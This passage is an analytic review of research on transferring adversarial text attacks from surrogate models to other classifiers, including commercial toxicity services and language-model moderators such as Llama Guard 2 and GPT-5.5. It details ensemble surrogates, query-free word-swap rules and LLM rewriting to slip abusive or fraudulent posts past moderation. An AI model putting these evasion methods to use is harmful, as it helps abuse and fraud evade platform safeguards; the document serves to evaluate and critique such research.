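All 63 models were trained on the same texts, but an outsider would rarely have the texts used to train a website's classifier. If chance associations in the shared texts cause much of the transfer, attacks developed on a surrogate trained on other texts should transfer less well, because "outlandish" may not be associated with the same label in them. Associations that reflect how people generally write should transfer better.

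In Gröndahl and Asokan's experiments, attacks guided by a logistic regression model did less damage to an LSTM when the two models were trained on different texts. The drop was smaller on restaurant reviews than on political speeches.

*Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (2021) goes further by giving the attacker access to neither the target nor its training data. The attack targets author profiling by replacing words that might reveal something about the writer. When the researchers trained its surrogate on a weakly labelled corpus (one labelled by a low-effort, error-prone method), the attack transferred well and pushed the target's performance below chance. As with a few of Rusert's pairs, this suggests that the surrogate had learned cues that the target also used. Profilers rely on wording habits that many writers share, and these may be easier to learn from a different corpus than patterns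 peculiar to one set of film reviews.

An attacker may also have to prepare examples in a domain similar to the target's. *Learn2Weight* (2022) describes such an attack, in which the transferred examples cause the target to perform poorly.

When a classifier is tested on attacked texts from a domain it wasn't trained on, some of its errors can come from the change of domain rather than the attack. Suppose a classifier trained on book reviews is 90% accurate on book reviews, 82% on unaltered film reviews and 70% on attacked film reviews. The attack lowered its accuracy on film reviews by 12 points, from 82% to 70%. Measuring from 90% would give a drop of 20 points, but 8 of those come from the change of domain.

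The models may also differ in class balance, the share of each category in their training data. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on image classifiers in which transfer weakened when the models differed in data source, architecture or class balance. The paper's own experiments alter images without a surrogate, so they do not retest this effect.

In text moderation, a difference in class balance could help or hinder the attacker. Suppose half the comments in the surrogate's training data were abusive, compared with 5% in the target's. If both models give the words the same weight as evidence, the target's odds for "abusive" will be 19 times lower than the surrogate's. An altered comment that scores 0.49 on the surrogate, just under a cut-off of 0.5, would score about 0.05 on the target. If the training sets were swapped, a comment that scores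 0.49 on the surrogate would score about 0.95 on the target, and the attack would fail. Real models will not follow this calculation exactly, and an operator who knows that abuse is rare may lower the cut-off, which would cancel some of the effect.

### An attack that transferred more than 80% of the time

Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) report in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* that their attack kept a success rate above 80% when they swapped examples between two classifiers. That rate looks very high compared with those in the 63-model study, but it covers only one dataset, Emotion, and one pair of models. One model is a version of BERT. The other is called TextCNN, but the paper describes it as an embedding layer followed by an LSTM layer, so it is not clear which architecture they used.

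The protocols differ in several ways.

| | 63-model study | Reversible Jump Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | News and short film reviews | Short texts that express an emotion, about 19 words each |
| Categories | Four for news, two for reviews | Six |
| Models | Pairs drawn from 63 | Two, in both directions |
| Replacement words | Dictionary synonyms | Words suggested by both a language model and a thesaurus |
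| Search | Greedy or genetic | Random steps, up to 1,000 |
| Measure | Transfer rate | "Successful rate", with no stated denominator |

The missing denominator explains little. The two classifiers mislabelled only 3% and 7% of the texts before the attack, so counting those errors as successes could add a few percentage points at most. The attack also succeeds on 97% to 99% of Emotion texts when it can query the target, so including or excluding its failures makes little difference.

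The number of categories could matter much more. A classifier that guesses evenly among its labels is wrong 83% of the time with six labels, 75% with four and 50% with two. Ni and colleagues changed about 7% of the words, or one or two words in a typical text. In a text this short, a single word may be the only clear sign of the emotion, and without it a second classifier could do little more than guess.

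Some of the categories are also close in meaning. In one published example, the attack changes "wonderful new friend" to "lovely new friend", and the BERT model's confidence in the correct label falls to 0.8%. Another attack changes the phrase to "beautiful new friend", which leaves the confidence at 94%. The dataset has separate labels for joy and love, so "lovely" presumably moved the text from one to the other. Any classifier trained on this data might make the same association, and a human reader could reasonably accept either label. The evaluation used automatic measures of similarity, grammar and fluency, which would not detect this ambiguity.

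Emotion labels seem easy to flip in general. When they could query the BERT model, all eight rival attacks succeeded more often on Emotion than on AG News. One attack's success rate was 15% on AG News and 48% on Emotion.

The search may also contribute, because it favours texts with a high value of (1 − F) × S, where F is the feedback classifier's score for the correct label and S is the similarity to the original. Unlike TextFooler's search, it therefore rewards lowering the score further after the label has flipped. But when several texts succeed, the attack returns one that is closest to the original or has the fewest changes, which may undo some of that further reduction.

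The replacement words are also more common than many of the dictionary synonyms in the 63-model study, such as "splendiferous" for "glorious". Both classifiers are likely to recognize a common word, but a rare word may be recognizable to only one of them.

Ni and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so we can't tell from their result how much each one contributes. Running the attack on AG News with the same two models would help, because Yuan and colleagues measured transfer on that dataset at 34.8% from the BERT family to convolutional networks and 16.9% in the other direction.

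## Attacks prepared on several surrogate models

A search guided by one surrogate will accept any swap that lowers that surrogate's score, even if the swap exploits a quirk no other model has. Guiding the search with several models makes this less likely. Suppose three classifiers each give a review a score of 0.90 for the correct label, "positive". One synonym changes their scores to 0.30, 0.90 and 0.90, and another changes them to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.55. A search guided by the first classifier picks the first synonym and stops, because that classifier's label has flipped. A search guided by the average score picks the second synonym, because it lowers the average to 0.60, while the first lowers it only to 0.70.

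A synonym that fools several surrogate models is more likely to fool another classifier than one that fools a single surrogate, because its effect does not depend on one model's quirk. This holds only if the surrogates are dissimilar. Two word-based networks, for example, may both treat a rare synonym as an unknown word, so fooling both shows little more than fooling one.

The idea comes from research on images. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) proposed that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. In its experiments, each of five image classifiers in turn served as the target while the attack used the other four. When any wrong label counted as success, the images transferred almost perfectly. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives the quantity that such an attack minimises:

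−log [ α₁J₁(x′, l′) + … + α_kJ_k(x′, l′) ] + λ‖x′ − x‖

Here J_i(x′, l′) is model i's score for the wrong label l′ that the attacker wants, and the weights α_i add up to 1. The first part shrinks as the weighted average of those scores rises. The second part keeps the altered image x′ close to the original x, and λ sets the balance between the two parts.

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as one can a pixel, so text attacks usually run a greedy search guided by the surrogates' average score instead of a single model's score. Yuan and colleagues averaged the logits, the raw outputs that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. An attack can lower the average enough to flip the ensemble's label without fooling every model. For example, if three models give the correct label scores of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, the average is 0.43 and the ensemble's label flips,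 although the third model is still right.

Averaging also tends to favour swaps that change the meaning of the text, since these work on nearly every competent classifier. A human check is therefore even more important when attacks transfer well from an ensemble than when they transfer well from one model.

### Which surrogates, and how many

Yuan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to choose ensembles from their 63 classifiers. For a single attack, it rates a set of models S by

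f(S) = average over targets t of [ highest r(s, t) among the members s of S ]

where r(s, t) is the transfer rate from s to t. A set scores well if, for each target, at least one member produces examples that often fool it.

In a hypothetical case, half the targets are word-based and half are character-based. Examples from model A fool 50% of the word-based targets and 20% of the character-based ones. The rates are 45% and 25% for model B, and 25% and 40% for model C. C is the weakest surrogate alone, averaging 32.5% compared with 35% for A and B. But if the better surrogate is used for each group, A and C together average 45%, while A and B average only 37.5%.

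For comparison, a senior researcher chose ensembles by hand, starting with the model whose examples transferred best and adding models that differed from it. The algorithm's ensembles usually transferred better, especially when they were small. Ensembles clearly did better than single surrogates, and in some cases their average transfer rate exceeded the average base transfer rate. Several dissimilar models can therefore be more useful to an attacker than a retrained copy of the target.

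Adding members beyond six brought smaller gains on both datasets and under both attacks. This may be because the 63 models come in only a few kinds. The ensemble of six for news under PWWS had two ELMo classifiers, three word-based networks and RoBERTa, and a seventh member would mostly have repeated one of these. In image research, *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports a regular relationship between success and the number of surrogates, though results for small ensembles vary widely depending on their members. The levelling off at six may be due more to this pool of models than to anything specific to text.

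The algorithm chose members by their measured transfer to the models in the pool, and the remaining models then served as the targets. An outside attacker can't measure transfer to a website's classifier in advance. Sixty of the 63 models were older networks, so the algorithm favoured surrogates that work well against those.

### Replacement rules that need no queries

Yuan and colleagues then used the ensemble to build a list of word swaps that someone could apply without running any classifier. For every word in every training text, they tried each permitted synonym and recorded how far it lowered the ensemble's logit for the correct label or raised the others. They averaged these changes over all texts with the same label to give each swap a priority for that label. The method alters a new text by applying swaps in order of priority, highest first, until it reaches the limit on changed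 words.

The table compares these rules with the two attacks that query the target. At most 30% of the words could be changed, and the figures in brackets are the average number of queries.

| Targets | Texts | Rules | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models | News | 69.0% (0) | 69.1% (176) | 82.4% (381) |
| All 63 models | Film reviews | 87.7% (0) | 92.0% (98) | 95.8% (131) |
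| BERT family | News | 33.0% (0) | 33.2% (178) | 65.5% (498) |
| BERT family | Film reviews | 58.3% (0) | 78.5% (98) | 92.8% (167) |

On news, the rules match PWWS without querying the target. But the genetic attack does much better, so PWWS understates what an attack with access to the target can achieve. Against the BERT family, the genetic attack succeeds about twice as often as the rules on news and leads them by more than 34 points on film reviews.

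A 30% limit is generous, allowing about six changes in a 20-word film review and about 11 in a 38-word news item. PWWS can stop when the label flips, but the rules receive no feedback from the target, so they keep replacing words until they reach the limit or run out of swaps. A text altered by the rules may therefore contain many more changes than one altered by PWWS, even if the target misclassifies both.

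The study reports no human check of these texts either, and replacing "excruciating" with "harrowing" can turn criticism of a serious film into praise.

The average over all 63 models includes the six that supplied the scores, and all the targets were trained on the same training set as the surrogates. Yuan and colleagues ran a fairer test on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, using three models that had played no part in finding the rules. The rules succeeded on 68.4% to 73.8% of texts, and TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% to 75.8% with about 24 queries per text. This is good evidence that the rules work on unfamiliar architectures. But on this task, changing one word can easily make a conclusion stop following, so the lack of a human check matters here too.

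The researchers proposed the rules mainly to diagnose models and find biases in training data. A classifier's owner can test it with the rules using one query per altered text, far fewer than a full search requires.

### Hiding an author from unknown classifiers

Anonymous writers don't know which classifier an investigator will use to identify them. Mutant-X replaces words until its own classifier attributes the text to the wrong author, but it lost most of its success when Gröndahl and Asokan retrained their target classifier. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues, 2021) kept Mutant-X's search but changed the classifier that guides it.

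Their ensemble is ten support vector machines (SVMs), used here as simple classifiers that draw straight boundaries between categories. Each SVM uses only 30 randomly chosen features of writing style, such as how often a letter or a word like "by" appears, and the ten vote on who wrote the text. The test texts were passages of about 500 words from a collection by 45 authors, split into groups of five. The researchers also made Mutant-X continue after the first wrong answer, since stopping there could hurt transfer.

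A search guided by one SVM changed that SVM's author prediction for 93.7% of documents, but it fooled a random forest only 1.6% of the time. The two classifiers had learned to rely on different features. The five most important features in one of the SVM's boundaries were all common words, including "by", "and" and "was", while the forest's top five included the frequency of the letter "a" and of the digit 1. Because each member of the ensemble uses only 30 features, a search guided by the ensemble has to disguise more aspects of the style.

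Haroon and colleagues tested the finished documents on 11 classifiers. The third column below gives the average for eight of them, excluding the SVM, the random forest and the ensemble that guided the searches. METEOR is an automatic measure of how closely two texts match, from 0 to 1.

| Classifier guiding the search | Misattributed, all 11 targets | Misattributed, other 8 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
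| One SVM | 18.3% | 12.3% | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 21.7% | 19.4% | 0.42 |
| Ensemble | 38.0% | 33.3% | 0.36 |

The ensemble's advantage also held against systems that used other features of the text, so it does not come only from testing on classifiers similar to those in the ensemble. But its documents match the originals less closely, which Haroon and colleagues attribute to the larger changes that transfer requires. Part of the gain may come from changing more of the text, whichever classifier guides the changes. Comparing attacks at equal METEOR scores would separate the effect of larger changes from the effect of using an ensemble. The rates also count every wrong attribution of an altered document, including any that a classifier would have made on the original.

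Retraining reduced the attack's success much less for the ensemble than for the forest. Documents prepared on one ensemble fooled newly trained ensembles 71.9% of the time, compared with 28.2% for forests.

The researchers expected attacks prepared on more varied ensembles to transfer better, so they built 40 ensembles with four levels of disagreement among the members. Attacks transferred worse from the ensembles with more disagreement. The researchers explained that Mutant-X relies on the ensemble's confidence, which is low and uninformative when members often disagree, even if the majority is right. They thought this problem was probably specific to Mutant-X. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024), a later theoretical paper, suggests that it may be more general, deriving a trade-off between how strongly an attack fools the ensemble's members and how diverse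 those members are. Adding a very different surrogate can therefore reduce transfer if that surrogate guides the attack poorly.

### SEP-Attack

The most recent of these attacks, described by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, combines four surrogates but does not always give them equal weight. Its score for a text X with correct label y is

δ(X) = w₁m₁(X) + w₂m₂(X) + w₃m₃(X) + w₄m₄(X)

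where w_n is a surrogate's weight and m_n is its margin, the score it gives y minus its highest score for any other label. A negative margin means that the surrogate is fooled.

The weights can change whether an attack fools the ensemble. Suppose one of two surrogates has a margin of −0.30 and the other +0.50. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is +0.10, so the ensemble still predicts the correct label. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.14, so it predicts a wrong one.

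Liu and colleagues' program generates the surrogates' weights at random and then selects four sets that differ from one another. It uses no information about the target, so the weights can't be used to tell which surrogate resembles it, although Liu and colleagues describe them as representing how well each surrogate's examples transfer. The different sets do make the candidate texts more varied, which is useful when the attacker may try several.

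For each set of weights, the search produces ten candidates by changing more words than the limit allows and then restoring those that matter least. The attack keeps ten of the resulting 40 candidates, ranking them by whether their scores on the ensemble stay low after small further changes. A candidate that works only in one exact wording may depend on a quirk of the surrogates. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found a similar pattern in image attacks, where images transferred better if small changes to them made little difference to the models' errors.

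Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 500 texts from each of four datasets. Of five classifiers (BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and TextCNN), they used four as surrogates and the fifth as the target. The success rates count only texts that the target originally labelled correctly.

| Texts | Target: BERT | Target: LSTM | Target: TextCNN | Best rival against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 70.2% | 78.5% | 75.9% | 63.1% |
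| AG News | 58.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 40.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 93.6% | 82.9% | 45.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 99.1% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 45.4% |

Training BERT on attacked texts as well lowered SEP-Attack's success on news to 33.3%, but on IMDB it still succeeded 85.4% of the time.

### What counts as a success

These rates are not comparable with most transfer rates, because an attack counts as successful if any of its ten candidates fools the target. The program prepares all ten in advance, so the target's answers do not guide the search, but the attacker may still have to submit up to ten texts to find one that works. Ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time, which matches the result for BERT on news. Because the candidates are versions of one text, their outcomes are probably correlated, and the success rate of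 a single candidate is probably higher than 8.5%, though the published totals are not enough to calculate it.

It is also hard to tell how the surrogates contribute, because Liu and colleagues do not report submitting ten versions with randomly chosen synonyms. That test would show how much of the success comes from having ten tries.

The competing methods in the last column all queried the target, with a cap of 100 queries per text. That is too few to rank every word of a long review, and TextFooler succeeded on only 7.1% of IMDB reviews when BERT was the target. On short reviews, where 100 queries cover much more of the text, it reached 76.1% against the LSTM, close to SEP-Attack's 78.5%. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can submit only a few texts, but it doesn't show that attacking without the target's scores works better in general.

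SEP-Attack also beat two earlier methods that use several surrogates, though both did far worse in its tests than in the papers that introduced them. The replacement rules succeeded on 23.5% of news texts against an LSTM, compared with 75.9% in the study by Yuan and colleagues. A stricter limit on how many words could be changed may explain part of this gap, since the printed examples from SEP-Attack fit a limit of 15%, half the rules' original limit. The surrogates also differed, and in the earlier study the LSTMs were in the pool used to choose which models supplied the scores.

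The other method applies TextFooler to an ensemble. In *Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems*, Kwon and Lee (2022) reported 71.64% success on film reviews, compared with 19.01% to 44.96% for examples from a single surrogate. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, it reached 19.1% to 26.2% on short film reviews, about what Kwon and Lee had found for their two weakest single surrogates. Differences in data and targets could account for some of the gap. Each method normally produces one text, but Liu and colleagues list a budget of ten tries for both and don't explain how they used it.

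The paper's own tests give little support to the step that ranks candidates by their near variants. Removing it lowered success against BERT on news only from 58.8% to 58.4%, or about two texts. The number of variants depends on the length of the text, and the published setting produces just one for texts of up to 50 words. Most news items and short reviews are that short, so their candidates are ranked using a single variant each.

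The ranking step's larger apparent effect on Yelp may come from a copying error. The same test gives 99.1% for the full attack and 92.7% without the ranking, but the main results and two tests of other settings all give 93.0% for the full attack. 99.1% is also the IMDB result for BERT. If 93.0% is right, the ranking adds 0.3 points on Yelp, not 6.4, and choosing varied weights instead of purely random ones adds 3.3 points, not 9.4.

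### Commercial services and language models as targets

In the main experiments, the surrogates were similar to the target. When BERT was the target, the surrogates included ALBERT and RoBERTa, and all five classifiers worked on the same datasets. Google's and Alibaba's sentiment services are a harder test because the researchers did not control their models or training data. The researchers attacked these services with 100 Yelp reviews, using ALBERT, RoBERTa, the LSTM and TextCNN as surrogates.

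SEP-Attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google's service, compared with 37.1% for the best rival with 100 queries. Against Alibaba's service, the rates were 64.1% and 59.8%. These percentages fit totals of 97 reviews for Google and 92 for Alibaba, presumably the reviews that each service had labelled correctly. On those totals, SEP-Attack led by 73 reviews to 36 on Google's service, which is unlikely to be chance, but by only 59 to 55 on Alibaba's, which could easily be chance.

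The researchers also used these four surrogates to attack three language models released in 2024 or earlier. On news, the attack succeeded 38.7% of the time against Llama 3 8B, 41.6% against Mistral 7B and 32.3% against GPT-3.5. On Yelp reviews, the rates were 65.0%, 72.9% and 64.4%. They compared the attack only with the two other surrogate-based methods, neither of which exceeded 23%.

A language model may give different answers to the same text if its settings allow randomness. An attacker with ten tries could then succeed on a borderline text without changing it. Liu and colleagues do not report repeated tests of the original texts, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect would matter most on news, where the three models labelled only 75% to 82% of the unaltered texts correctly.

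They also do not report asking people whether the altered texts kept their meaning, and the printed examples give reason to doubt it. One film review's "good performances" weakens to "adequate performances", while "engaging" becomes "implicate" and "challenged" becomes "disproved", which leaves parts of the review close to nonsense. A restaurant's "great" soup becomes "whopping". Most readers would probably still recognise these reviews as positive, but a 15% limit allows about 32 changes in a 215-word review. Many of the reviews counted in the near-perfect rates on IMDB may therefore no longer have a clear sentiment.

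### A generator trained on other attacks

In *CT-GAT*, Lv, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained the language model BART on successful attacks from the TCAB collection, which covers hate speech and sentiment, instead of building surrogates for the target's task. BART learned to turn an original text into its attacked version and could then alter new texts without feedback from any classifier.

The attack was tested on ten datasets for tasks such as detecting spam and misinformation, against a BERT classifier for each. Success ranged from 4.2% on one set of emails to 99.3% on Founta, a collection of abusive posts. The generator does not use the target's outputs, but the attack keeps submitting new versions, so successful attacks took between 6 and 93 queries on average. Some of the attacks used to train the generator targeted hate speech classifiers, so Founta was not a new task for it.

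Unlike the evaluation of SEP-Attack, this one included human judges, five people who compared 40 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two datasets. They judged 83.5% of the altered Founta posts to be still abusive and 96.5% of the altered texts in the other dataset to still contain sensitive information. If the Founta sample is typical, the valid success rate on that dataset is about 83% rather than 99.3%.

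## Transfer to commercial services and language-model moderators

An outside attacker's target usually belongs to a company that chose its own model and training data. In 2018, Li and colleagues tested whether their TEXTBUGGER attack would transfer to such targets. They trained a logistic regression, a convolutional network and an LSTM, and used white-box access to these local models to alter texts until the models mislabelled them. They then submitted the altered texts to other classifiers, including commercial services that detected toxic comments or rated sentiment.

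### Toxicity services in 2018

The toxicity tests used Wikipedia comments from a public competition, half of them toxic. The table compares the transferred texts with a direct attack, in which the target's own scores guided the search. The second column gives accuracies, and all other figures are attack success rates.

| Target | Accuracy before attack | Surrogate: logistic regression | Surrogate: convolutional | Surrogate: LSTM | Direct attack |
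|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | 98.7% | 38.1% | 26.4% | 23.1% | 60.1% |
| IBM's classifier | 85.3% | 32.2% | 27.1% | 26.5% | 61.8% |
| Facebook's fastText | 84.3% | 29.0% | 25.7% | 25.9% | 58.2% |
| Aylien | 74.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 31.4% | 68.4% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 28.1% | 82.1% |

Averaged over the three surrogates, transferred attacks retained between 46% and 65% of the direct attack's success. Logistic regression, the simplest surrogate, did best against four of the five targets.

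Li and colleagues trained two of these targets themselves on the competition's comments, using software from IBM and Facebook. Perspective may also have been trained on those comments, since Jigsaw, which runs it, lent its name to the competition. Its accuracy of 98.7% on the unaltered comments, well above the 93.5% of the best local model, makes that more likely. Aylien and ParallelDots are therefore the clearest tests of a target trained on different data, but they were also the least accurate on the unaltered comments.

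The success rates would overstate the attack's effect if they included comments that a service mislabelled before the attack. ParallelDots got 27.6% of the unaltered comments wrong, almost the same as the 28.1% success rate for texts prepared on the LSTM. The description of the test doesn't make clear whether earlier errors were counted, but the results on film reviews suggest that the researchers left them out. Microsoft's sentiment service mislabelled 32.5% of the unaltered short reviews, while the success rate for those prepared on the LSTM was only 17.7%. If that rate included earlier errors, the service would have been much more accurate after the attack, which is unlikely. The reviews that the LSTM labelled correctly may have been easier than average, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

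Transfer was weaker on long film reviews. Texts prepared on the local models succeeded between 14.5% and 31.4% of the time against fastText and the services of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, compared with 70% to 100% for direct attacks. (Two of IBM's three figures are identical to those for the local LSTM in the column beside them, so they may be a copying error.)

Li and colleagues concluded that transfer lets an attacker get around a service's call limits. That holds for an attacker who can accept a success rate of a quarter or a half. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the companies, which replied that they would fix them in the next version.

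These figures are now historical. *Optimus* (2025) describes Perspective as built on a multilingual version of BERT, which was not released until late 2018, so the attack probably targeted an earlier system. Perspective is about to close, and it is unclear which of the other services still operate.

### Transfer between language-model moderators

Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, measured how well attacks transfer between general language models that moderate posts by following written instructions.

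The attacks started from 5,002 Chinese texts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The texts cover advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography and spam. For each moderator, a language model rewrote the texts over up to 12 rounds, guided by the moderator's decisions and stated reasons. A rewrite counted as a success if the moderator passed it and the same language model, used separately as a judge, found the harmful meaning still recognisable.

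Jian and colleagues tested transfer with 1,000 final rewrites for each of three moderators: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each set to the other two moderators without adapting it further. The rewrites succeeded 72.3% to 76.6% of the time against the moderator that had guided the rewriting, and 48.7% to 55.4% of the time against the others.

Roughly half the rewrites therefore got past a moderator that was not used to prepare them, but many of the texts would have got past it anyway. When the researchers submitted all 5,002 texts without rewriting them, GPT-5.5 missed 31.7%, Claude 36.2% and Gemini 37.1%. The last two columns below correct for this. They are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

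| Source | Target | Success on target | Target missed without rewriting | Added by transfer | Share of the direct attack's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 50.3% | 36.2% | 14.1 points | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini | 55.4% | 37.1% | 18.3 points | 51% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 48.7% | 31.7% | 17.0 points | 41% |
| Claude | Gemini | 52.9% | 37.1% | 15.8 points | 44% |
| Gemini | GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 31.7% | 21.1 points | 51% |
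| Gemini | Claude | 52.5% | 36.2% | 16.3 points | 44% |

In the first row, rewrites prepared against GPT-5.5 raise Claude's miss rate from 36.2% to 50.3%, an increase of 14.1 points. Attacking Claude directly raises it to 73.2%, an increase of 37 points, so the transferred attack produces 38% of the direct attack's increase.

The correction is approximate because the baselines and direct results cover all 5,002 texts, while each transfer result covers a sample of 1,000. GPT-5.5's sample was easier than average for the attacker, with 76.6% success on GPT-5.5 itself versus 73.1% on the full set. Random sampling would rarely produce a gap that large. The corrected figures could be off by a few points, but hardly by enough to account for the difference between transfer and direct attack.

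The gains are also net figures. Rewriting can lead the target to catch a text it would otherwise have missed, or change the text's meaning so much that it no longer counts as a successful evasion. When either happens, the number of texts that got through only because of the rewriting is higher than the gain.

The paper divides success on the target by success on the source, which gives ratios of 0.66 to 0.73. These are not transfer rates, because both figures are measured over all 1,000 rewrites, and some that fooled the target may have failed against the source. With GPT-5.5 as the source and Claude as the target, 766 rewrites fooled GPT-5.5 and 503 fooled Claude. If all 503 are among the 766, the transfer rate is 66%. But as many as 234 of the 503 could have failed against GPT-5.5, which would leave 269 of 766, or 35%.

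The baseline is also a kind of transfer result. People wrote the original texts to get past a platform's moderation, and the researchers kept only those that showed signs of deliberate disguise. About a third of these also got past language models that their writers had presumably never tested them on. This fraction isn't a transfer rate for human evasion, because the collection leaves out every attempt the platforms caught.

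### How far the moderator results reach

The automated judge of meaning is the weakest part of the measurement, because human reviewers found harmful meaning almost as often in the rewrites it rejected as in those it accepted. The reviewers checked 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator and found harmful meaning in 228 of the 272 that the judge had accepted (84%) and in 128 of the 166 that it had rejected (77%).

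Jian and colleagues treat their success rates as a lower bound because the judge rejects so many valid rewrites, but these numbers alone don't establish that. If 84% of the successes against GPT-5.5 are valid, the direct success rate against it falls from 73.1% to about 61%. Adding back the valid rewrites that the judge rejected would raise the rate above 73.1% only if the judge had rejected more than about 15% of all rewrites after GPT-5.5 had passed them.

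False successes could distort the transfer results more than the direct results, as could word swaps that change a text's meaning. If 16% of the 766 successes against GPT-5.5 had lost their original meaning, and Claude passed all of them, they would make up about 124 of the 503 successes on Claude. Valid rewrites that the judge rejected would offset some of this distortion. The human check covered rewrites tested on the moderators they were prepared against, so it doesn't measure the net effect for transferred rewrites.

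All the moderators in this test also used the same written instructions for each category of harm, so the surrogate applied exactly the target's policy. Outside attackers seldom have this advantage. X, for example, withholds its prompts. A surrogate with different instructions might allow a text that the target's policy forbids, or block one that it permits, whichever language models are used.

Those instructions also told the moderators to avoid blocking on weak evidence, at least for advertising, which probably raised the baseline. The benchmark contains no harmless texts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. A platform with stricter instructions would catch more of these posts but also remove more harmless ones.

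Success depended heavily on the language model that did the rewriting. The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which reached a 73.0% success rate against Gemini. Qwen3-32B reached 39.9%, less than 3 percentage points above Gemini's miss rate without rewriting. GPT-5.5 reached 12.3%, because it answered 79% of the requests with a refusal, a warning or a harmless version. The transfer test used only DeepSeek's rewrites, and an attacker with a weaker model, or one that refuses more often, might have few successful rewrites to transfer.

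Each moderator received only a text and an instruction, without the context and further checks of a platform's full pipeline. All the texts are Chinese, so the results may depend on forms of disguise that aren't possible in other languages.

### From small classifiers to a dedicated moderation model

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) lists several kinds of filter, including prompted language models, commercial moderation services and BERT-type classifiers trained to filter. Attacks may transfer less easily between these kinds than between three general models given the same instructions.

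In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tested whether attacks on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers transfer to Llama Guard 2, an early, eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's moderation model. They trained the classifiers to detect toxicity using a Jigsaw dataset of comments that people wrote and ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups that a language model generated. They then used a white-box attack to replace words until the classifiers gave the wrong answer, and submitted the successful texts to Llama Guard 2.

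| Dataset | Surrogate | Llama Guard 2's accuracy drop | Transfer rate, toxic texts | Transfer rate, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | BERT | 7.9 points | 42.2% | 14.6% |
| ToxiGen | RoBERTa | 4.9 points | 30.8% | 8.3% |
| Jigsaw | BERT | 2.2 points | 26.3% | 3.1% |
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa | 0.5 points | 18.9% | 1.8% |

Before the change, Llama Guard 2 correctly labelled 68.5% of the ToxiGen texts and 90.5% of the Jigsaw texts. The transfer rates count texts that it had labelled correctly before the change.

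On ToxiGen, between 31% and 42% of the toxic texts that Llama Guard 2 had caught got past it after being altered. These are the only texts that matter to someone trying to get abuse past a filter. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call the transfer negligible, which fits the totals better than the toxic texts. The totals are low because they also include harmless texts altered to look toxic, and few of those fooled Llama Guard 2.

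The Jigsaw results provide little evidence about Llama Guard 2's resistance to attack. Even without an attack, the model flagged only about 6.5% of the toxic comments, since its list of hazards does not cover ordinary rudeness, so it would not work for a website that wanted to remove insults. The test set contained 583 toxic comments, so the transfer rates for toxic Jigsaw texts probably rest on fewer than 40 of them. The model's 90.5% accuracy comes mostly from labelling nearly everything safe in a sample where about 92% of the comments were harmless.

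Furniturewala and Zubiaga report 80.45% success when attacking Llama Guard 2 directly on ToxiGen. This figure isn't directly comparable with the transfer rates. Llama Guard 2 labelled only 69.2% of the unaltered texts correctly, so the successes must include texts that it already mislabelled. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The direct attack lowered it by roughly 47 points, to at most about 22%, while the transferred texts lowered it by 5 to 8 points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga do not report asking people whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

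Success rates drop even more sharply when attacks on images are transferred. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), images altered to make one moderation model flag safe content succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on that model and 0.7% to 3.7% on three others. The paper attributes the drop to differences in how the models encode images. The Chinese rewrites may have transferred better because they relied only on a moderator's outputs, while this attack and the one on BERT and RoBERTa were tuned to a particular model's internals, but the tasks and targets differ too much to be sure.

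By contrast, *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that harmful prompts prepared with Llama 3.1 8B got past two versions of Llama Guard and two OpenAI moderation services about 82% of the time on average. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the unaltered prompts the same filters miss.

None of these studies tested its texts on a live website, and no published transfer test on one is known. Commercial services, such as the Google and Alibaba sentiment services that SEP-Attack was tested on, are closer to a website's moderation system than a laboratory model is, but their output is only one input to a website's decision. The posts that Jian and colleagues collected got past real platforms, but nobody prepared them on a known surrogate, and the number of similar posts that the platforms stopped is not public.

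### Targets whose labels vary

The moderators discussed so far all chose from a fixed set of answers. A language model can also reply with a label that isn't among its options, such as "happy" when the options include "joy". Other classifiers give each text as many labels as seem to apply. An ordinary surrogate returns exactly one label from a fixed list, so its answers don't correspond directly to those of either kind of target.

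*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* solves this by grouping the target's answers into a few broad categories and training the surrogate on those.

1. Submit 50 texts to the target and record whatever labels come back.
2. Use a public language model to turn each text and its labels into a list of numbers, so that texts and labels with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Sort the 50 lists into three groups by similarity. "Joy", "love" and "happy" would probably fall into the same group.
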